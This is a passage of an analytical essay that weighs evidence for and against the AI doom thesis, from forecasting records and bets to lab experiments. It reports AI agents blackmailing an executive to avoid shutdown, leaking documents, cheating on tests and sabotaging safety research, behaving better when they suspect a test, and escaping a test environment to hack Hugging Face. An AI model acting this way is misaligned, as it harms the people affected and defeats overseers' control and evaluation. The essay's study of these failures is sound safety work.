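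Recht's class is still a reasonable place to start. Suppose someone gives the doom theory a 1% chance of being right, then finds evidence about AI that is 20 times as probable if the theory is right as if it is wrong. Their estimate should rise to about 17%. Reaching 95% would take a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900. The failed prophecies are a good reason to demand strong evidence, but the evidence about AI still needs to be examined.

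### Forecasts over decades

A broader doubt is that nobody can predict events decades ahead, which would count against confident optimists as much as against Yudkowsky and Soares. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and various borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly and rarely to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

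*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measured forecasters' accuracy with a statistic called AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went on to acquire them than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Specialists scored 0.97 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts, and generalists scored 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, with a score of 0.86 on even the easiest task, forecasting five years ahead. Specialists had no advantage on borders, but their lead on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts looked further ahead.

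So people can sometimes foresee a good deal over 25 years. But AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases. Someone who gave 90% to every country that later got the bomb and 80% to every country that didn't would have a perfect AUC despite absurd probabilities. We therefore can't judge from a good AUC whether 95% is a sensible figure for doom. The forecasters of 1988 could also compare Pakistan with Norway and knew how earlier countries had built their bombs, while people forecasting doom have no superintelligences to compare.

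Older forecasts are often impossible to score. Open Philanthropy found that many are too vague and that others concern quantities that may no longer be reliably measured. The book's thesis is also loosely worded, which could make it impossible to score.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Yudkowsky once feared doom from another technology. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it.

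In his 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel uses this and other examples to argue that Yudkowsky is biased towards "dramatic and overconfident predictions". One defence is that people shouldn't hold a youthful mistake against him, any more than they would a silly high school essay. Garfinkel answers that few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and devote years to the problem. He admits, however, that he picked the examples that came to mind and didn't look for Yudkowsky's successes.

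A commenter on the essay objects that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that other thinkers look more reliable mostly because they never made big claims. That is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. Garfinkel replies that originating an idea doesn't make someone good at estimating its probability, and he seems right. People deciding what to do about AI need to know whether the chance of doom is 5% or 99%, and a pioneer may be too attached to his theory to judge that chance well.

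Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the closest precedent in his record for the AI forecast. It failed because the technology didn't arrive, so whether that technology would have destroyed the planet is still unknown. The failure is a reason to distrust his confidence, and especially his dates, but it isn't a case of people surviving a machine he said would kill everyone.

### The debate with Hanson

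In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky thought a single project might produce an AI that could improve itself, using each improvement to make the next, and leave the rest of the world far behind in a short time, perhaps weeks or less. Hanson expected many firms to build on each other's work, so no project would get far ahead.

Progress so far looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have AIs of similar ability, which they built over years at enormous expense. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and writes that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks would amount to much, and has since admitted that he was mistaken. Hanson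 seems to have been wrong too. He expected computer simulations of human brains to come before other AI of human ability, and nobody is close to making one.

The debate isn't quite over, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities could still come. Yudkowsky expected it to come mainly from AI that speeds up AI research, which has only recently begun to matter. Since Collier wrote, AI has gone from contest mathematics to solving famous open problems.

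A sudden jump in AI capability would matter for the doom argument because it would leave developers less time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on one. Without some radical discontinuity, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. An AI that improves slowly could still become dangerous, but Collier is right to doubt that doom is certain.

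Collier also notices that Yudkowsky's conclusion has stayed the same while his picture of AI has changed completely. In 2006 he assumed programmers would write an AI by hand and expected its values to shift drastically as it rewrote itself. In the book, he and Soares argue that an AI will have strange values because nobody writes it by hand. Both arguments could be good, and Collier reports that Soares still believed the older one in 2022. But since Yudkowsky kept his conclusion after learning that AI works quite differently from what he had assumed, it's fair to wonder what evidence could have changed it.

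### The bet with Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, shares Yudkowsky's concern about AI but expected smoother progress. In late 2021 the two looked for a question on which their predictions differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best secondary-school students. According to Christiano's February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

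Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Math Olympiad problems (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score the same month. Christiano conceded, but he did better with his forecast that an AI had only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved that problem, which was the sixth.

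Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit each of them should get for being right. Yudkowsky had given the result about twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2, or one "bit" of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

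One bit isn't much, and Yudkowsky also thought the result unlikely. His Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, was about 0.71, and Christiano's was about 0.85. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One commenter at the time believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, though forecasters in a large tournament that year also thought a gold medal unlikely.

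The bet concerned the speed of progress. Christiano wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The change in his takeoff estimate is the bet's only real link to the doom argument. He didn't think the result would reveal much about the nature of intelligence, and the bet had nothing to do with whether an AI's goals would match its developers' intentions.

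Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about AI for years but struggled to find anything to bet on that would test their deepest disagreement early, which is perhaps the most telling part. Christiano reports that they also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make surprising predictions of his own. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was difficult to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win before 2045 without the world ending.

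Christiano has since become much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

### The bet with Caplan

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Yudkowsky's fear is fanciful, and the two have bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). For the bet, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first because a pessimist who was right could never collect.

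The bet shows very little about what Yudkowsky believed, because someone who was sure the world would survive could have accepted it as a loan. Yudkowsky gains $100 if doom comes by 2030 and loses $100 if it doesn't. Those stakes would imply that he thought doom at least 50% likely if he couldn't profit from holding the money, but he can invest the $100 for almost 13 years. Doubling it in that time takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and shares have often done better.

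The bet's outcome won't settle much either. Caplan can collect in 2030 simply because nobody has built a superintelligence, which wouldn't be evidence against the thesis. The bet also has the same flaw as the record of extinction forecasts, since a win for Caplan is the only result anyone could report. He remarks that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn did. That may show they have less faith in the thesis than they profess, but someone can accept it without expecting doom by a particular year.

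### The book after a year

In September 2026, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed the year and considered how the book had aged. They wrote that AI agents had become far more capable and then begun to slip out of control, breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies by July. They also said that swarms of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

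These events fit the book, and some resemble the early part of its story about Sable, the AI that steals a copy of itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares never wrote down what they expected in the first year or how likely they thought it was, so a reader can't tell how many other outcomes would have fit the book equally well.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it made numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put the figure nearer 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. These results support their judgement about how quickly AI improves, but don't yet support the part of the scenario in which the AI kills everyone.

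### What the critics expected

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including Todd himself, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

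In autumn 2026, Pinker and Alexander argued partly over this sort of record. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's past doubts about language models. In 2023, for instance, Pinker had noted that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon.

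Pinker based these doubts on a theory that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, so intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising. Alexander answers that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at nearly everything, and that the AIs that translate best also write the best sonnets, often without special training in either. The evidence favours Alexander here. If Pinker's theory were a good guide to language models, their progress should have been much more uneven across tasks.

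Pinker also argues that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The recent successes in mathematics don't refute this, because proofs don't require experiments. If experiments take a long time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is, a superintelligence might find it harder to invent the "weird technology" that Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use to kill people. This point is more relevant to the doom argument than Pinker's failed predictions are, and it remains unresolved.

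In November, Pinker (2026) discussed Alexander's own forecasts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, which gave 2027 as the most likely year, and 2027 was about six weeks away when Pinker wrote. Pinker concedes that the authors' median estimates were somewhat later. He also notes that Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

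The joke is a fair complaint about any single estimate that nobody can check. But a forecaster who gives probabilities for many events can check them against what happened, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, while vague doubts about progress are harder to score. A victory for Alexander would not vindicate Yudkowsky and Soares. Robbins points out that he and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban, and even Alexander's higher figure is far below Soares's 95%.

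### Who foresaw helpful chatbots?

Early chatbots could be alarming. In 2023 Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage and sent him angry, jealous messages when it failed. By September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and, according to Collier, such open hostility was "vanishingly rare". Developers had found fairly effective ways to make language models polite and useful.

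It is hard to find anyone who clearly predicted this. In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined asking a machine to get your mother out of a burning building, which it does by blowing the building up. He concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine shares all your values. Any current chatbot would understand the request well enough not to suggest an explosion, and Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that people at MIRI should therefore have become more hopeful. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. A 2013 post by Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI employee, titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, gives their reply some support.

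That reply preserves the claim about superintelligence, but it leaves out how weaker systems have behaved. Chatbots understand ordinary requests and usually carry them out as the user meant, and nothing in the parable would have led a reader to expect that.

Pinker has a better claim to have partly predicted the helpful chatbot. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so an AI clever enough to be dangerous wouldn't badly misread its instructions. He was right that understanding would come with ability, but the ability came much sooner than he expected. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. Companies later used versions of this method to train helpful chatbots, but Christiano's work on it doesn't show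 that he predicted its success.

Chatbots have been easy to make helpful, which should count somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares. This result is more likely if training gives developers much control over what an AI does than if it gives them hardly any. Yudkowsky's sketch of five stages does begin with AIs that seem compliant, but he published it in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT was released, so it did not predict helpful chatbots in advance. The evidence is modest, though, because companies reward helpful behaviour directly.

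## What controlled experiments on AI agents show

A chatbot's everyday politeness is weak evidence of how it would act in situations it wasn't trained for. Researchers can set up such situations, run them hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. They can't test a superintelligence this way, but they can test the doom argument's claims about how training shapes an AI's goals and how an AI pursues them.

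### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to serve American interests, a goal the firm's new leadership did not share. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

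Models often wrote down their reasoning before acting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes a model reasoning that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests, and that the best way to prevent this was to use "the compromising information about Kyle's affair". Nobody had told the model to value its own survival. Similarly, Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

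Some models also leaked confidential documents, and in a deliberately extreme scenario, many cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed "at least some willingness" to do such things, and that they did so through deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. Anthropic also says it knew of no such case in real use.

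Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few honest options and had placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a few emails, so the 96% blackmail rate is no guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. But the rate is hard to reconcile with the view that companies had already made their models reliably decent. Blackmail nearly disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so the models weren't behaving badly at random.

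The experiment is stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than for the claim that training produces the wrong goals. The researchers instructed the models to serve American interests, and the models pursued that goal by ruthless means. Training had failed to rule out those means, which is a different failure from giving the AI a strange goal of its own.

### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. When they then asked it a selected set of questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

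The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and behaved normally. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class, and it also behaved normally. So insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The original model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would slip security holes into a stranger's program, and to have acted like that assistant in other situations.

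Companies sometimes reward cheating by accident when they train models, and an Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid examined the effects in November 2025. The team gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

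The team found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. Apparently, the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from the model learning that it was the sort of model that breaks rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that further Anthropic research in August 2026 again linked cheating learned in training to more serious misbehaviour later.

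Cheating can spread among AI agents without any new training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see each other's submissions in a shared record. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Agents of this kind rarely cheated alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

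Rejecting the cheat didn't help much, as 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly cite Betley's and MacDiarmid's results as evidence that developers can change an AI's character without meaning to. Vaid's results are less relevant to their claim about goals, because the agents may have taken a teammate's cheating as a sign of what the job allowed. All three sets of results make it harder to treat an AI's misconduct as isolated faults that engineers can patch one at a time. But since bad examples made models worse in general, good examples might have the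 opposite effect.

### Good training can spread too

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's older models. They first asked why Claude had blackmailed people, and concluded that its safety training had consisted mostly of chats and had hardly covered work as an agent, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave.

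In three tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, the model gave in 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

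The researchers then wrote training conversations that were much less like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as the best training on test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had improved test scores without reducing misconduct on the audit.

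In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related runs, the benefits of the constitution training persisted through a later stage of training by trial and error.

These results show that safety training sometimes carries over to new situations, which is one test of whether developers can control a model's goals. That is hard to explain if training changes only surface behaviour. But the results fall well short of testing the change Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. Anthropic chose both the training and the tests, and people could overrule every model it tested. The team doesn't think its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating,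 and it calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

The researchers' first remedy mostly failed, and they found a better one by comparing many versions of the training data. They admit they don't fully understand why some of it works. Barnett and his co-authors would recognise this as the normal way to make a technology safe, while Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that it required a second try.

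Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but Lindsey works with newer models. It is also consistent with Kutasov's results, since that team found that the most obvious kind of training did not generalize. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on test-like cases, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

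*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for hope. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who each had up to eight hours. However, all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could see whether they were succeeding. Nobody would have such a test for an AI that hid its goals.

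In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, because a method that works well today might fail on a system able to outwit the people testing it.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

An early experiment by the research group Palisade suggested the opposite. Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, which was too strong for them to beat fairly. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. The later and more capable o3 did so in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. However, a model that is better at hacking might try it more often simply because it can see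 how, without being any less honest.

The newest figures, from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, look much better. The security company Gray Swan launched this public comparison of 20 models in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

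| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. However, it pays for the public tests itself and keeps the scenarios secret so that companies can't train on them.

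The comparison counts against the view that developers have hardly any influence over how their AIs behave. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Google's newest models also did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though that comparison isn't quite like for like because Flash models are Google's cheaper line.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, don't show the same improvement. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on models that had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to get round the rules, and how often did not depend on how capable the model was. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI concludes that the details of training matter more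 than ability.

Two months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To measure what the model would attempt by itself, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer in Gray Swan's ranking, came out soon after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour in between, or the two tests may measure different things, since an agent that is careful about storage space may still be reckless when its task is hacking. Either way, smarter models don't consistently cheat less or more. These results count mildly against the doom arguments that predict steadily worsening misconduct.

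A low cheating rate can still mean many incidents. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks cheats 8,000 times in a million tasks, and a more capable agent can do more damage each time.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, criticises this kind of research by comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, then studied his own recordings and found that Nim mostly copied signs his teachers had just made.

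Summerfield and his co-authors think research on scheming AIs has similar faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, many studies lack proper controls, and researchers describe models as wanting or plotting when a simpler explanation would do. They also object to contrived scenarios. If a story contains a threat and a secret that could be used to counter it, a model trained to continue text may just write the expected next scene.

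This criticism gets some support from a member of Anthropic's own alignment team, who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers who want a vivid result will probably keep adjusting the scenario until they get one. That affects how we should read the 96%, but it doesn't mean the models' emails were faked.

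Defenders of contrived scenarios can compare them to crash tests. Engineers drive cars into concrete walls to learn what happens in a rare situation that some driver will eventually face. With millions of AI agents at work, rare situations come up often, which justifies testing for them. But these tests don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, just as crash tests don't measure how often cars crash.

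Researchers have improved their controls and are getting better at measuring cheating. Betley's team ruled out insecure code alone as the reason the model became misaligned by using a control in which the code was requested for a computer security class. Vaid preregistered the experiments and, in some of them, changed only the label on a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or another AI having to judge what counts as cheating.

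To say that a model "schemed" is to claim that a plan guided its behaviour over time, and one transcript can't establish that. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive. The doom argument, though, depends less on the word used than on whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome when people put obstacles in its way.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, so good behavior in a test may reveal little about how it would act in real use. Anthropic saw signs of this problem in its blackmail experiment. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't randomly assign runs to these two groups, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The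 model might also have been more likely to call the story fake in runs where it was already going to behave well.

Models don't always write down such suspicions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for the ones they leave out. While a language model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe that list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have captured much of the information in the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without saying so.

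According to a summary by monkfrom.earth, Claude showed awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in a common programming test and in less than 1% of real conversations. If tests and real use differ this much, misbehavior rates measured in tests can be badly misleading. For example, a hypothetical model might suspect a test in 90% of laboratory runs and behave perfectly in those, but misbehave in 20% of the others. Researchers would measure a misbehavior rate of 2%. If the model suspected a test only 1% of the time in real use, its rate there would be almost 20%.

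Experiments can also overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 60% of the time when it treats its situation as a story and 1% of the time when it treats it as real. With the same chances of suspicion, researchers would measure a rate of about 54% in the laboratory, but the rate in real use would be under 2%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with blackmail, and that Claude treated the emails as the opening of a drama.

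Better tests can separate concealment from successful training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test, then measured its behaviour again. The model misbehaved somewhat more, but generally still no more than earlier models. So some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but much of the improvement was real. This check works only if the researchers have found the right signals.

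AI agents are getting harder to monitor and test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that when testers asked about it afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. The same model has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking, at 0.8%. The signs of awareness are a reason not to take that figure at face value until researchers have repeated the test with awareness suppressed, though they don't show that it is false.

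A model that misbehaves only because it thinks it is in a test can still do harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

### Alien or human drives?

Barnett and colleagues quote the six examples Yudkowsky and Soares give of AIs' "alien drives". Three come from tests or ordinary programming: Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and writing self-copying programs, several models choosing to let a person die, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks. The others are Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users excessively, and chatbots driving people into delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues note that Hitler was a real person and reply that all six behaviours are recognisably human.

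Much of the laboratory evidence supports their view. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Stories about decent AIs also reduced blackmail. Both results are consistent with a model that draws on characters from its training text. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion about emergent misalignment. They found an internal feature that strongly influenced the bad behaviour and, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. A few hundred good examples restored the model's earlier behaviour.

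Kutasov and colleagues think the models probably learned to expect villainous AIs from science fiction. A model that acts like a fictional AI is imitating characters that people wrote, not the way most people live. The team also found that a model can describe what Claude believes and then give a different answer when asked what it believes itself. This happened even with Claude Opus 4.5. So the friendly character may not account for everything the model does.

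The word "human" is also very broad. Language models learn from human writing, which describes almost every kind of misconduct, so nearly anything they do in words will resemble something a person once did. If blackmail, flattery and mass murder all count as expressions of human drives, it is hard to think of anything a chatbot could do that wouldn't count. Barnett and his co-authors accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having a theory that fits everything, but their own theory is vulnerable to the same charge.

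They also argue that people who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But humans vary a great deal, and the six examples resemble the worst of them, so this similarity is not very reassuring. Whether an AI's desires are human-like or alien still matters for the book's thesis. The doom argument usually explains how misalignment leads to extinction by supposing that a machine with alien desires might have no use for people, whereas a tyrant with human desires would normally want subjects, admirers or descendants.

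Yudkowsky and Soares also cite as evidence the bizarre things models do in response to exotic inputs, such as text that people devised to defeat their safety training. Barnett and his co-authors answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence's usual inputs to be chosen by an adversary. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a powerful AI could choose its own surroundings. It might seek out or create whatever its training had accidentally taught it to prefer, much as people invented the sweetener sucralose.

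This suggests an experiment in which researchers could offer a model a very wide choice of conversations, tasks and imaginary users, including strange ones that no designer had in mind. They would generate variations on whatever it chose and repeat the process many times to see where its preferences led. Human volunteers would go through the same procedure. Judges who didn't know which choices came from people would then try to pick out the machine's.

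The human-drives theory predicts that the model will prefer things a person could recognise as worth wanting, perhaps interesting problems or grateful users. Under the alien-drives theory, its preferences would drift towards things nobody would want, such as conversations with users who send meaningless text that resembles gratitude only to the model. One odd choice wouldn't be enough evidence of alien drives, since it might be the model's equivalent of an optical illusion. The model would have to show the preference in different settings, and either give up something else or take several steps to satisfy it.

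Researchers should also run the procedure on models trained without stories about rebellious machines and, where they can, keep the models from recognising that they are being tested. If the models' favourites stayed recognisably human from one generation to the next, however far the search went, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose much of their reason for thinking that an AI's goals lie "vanishingly" far from ours.

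## What real incidents show

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models for other people to use. OpenAI hadn't asked for this, and it took nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in. Nobody scripted the incident, so it avoids a common objection to the blackmail experiments, which is that researchers wrote a story and the models merely continued it.

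### The Hugging Face break-in

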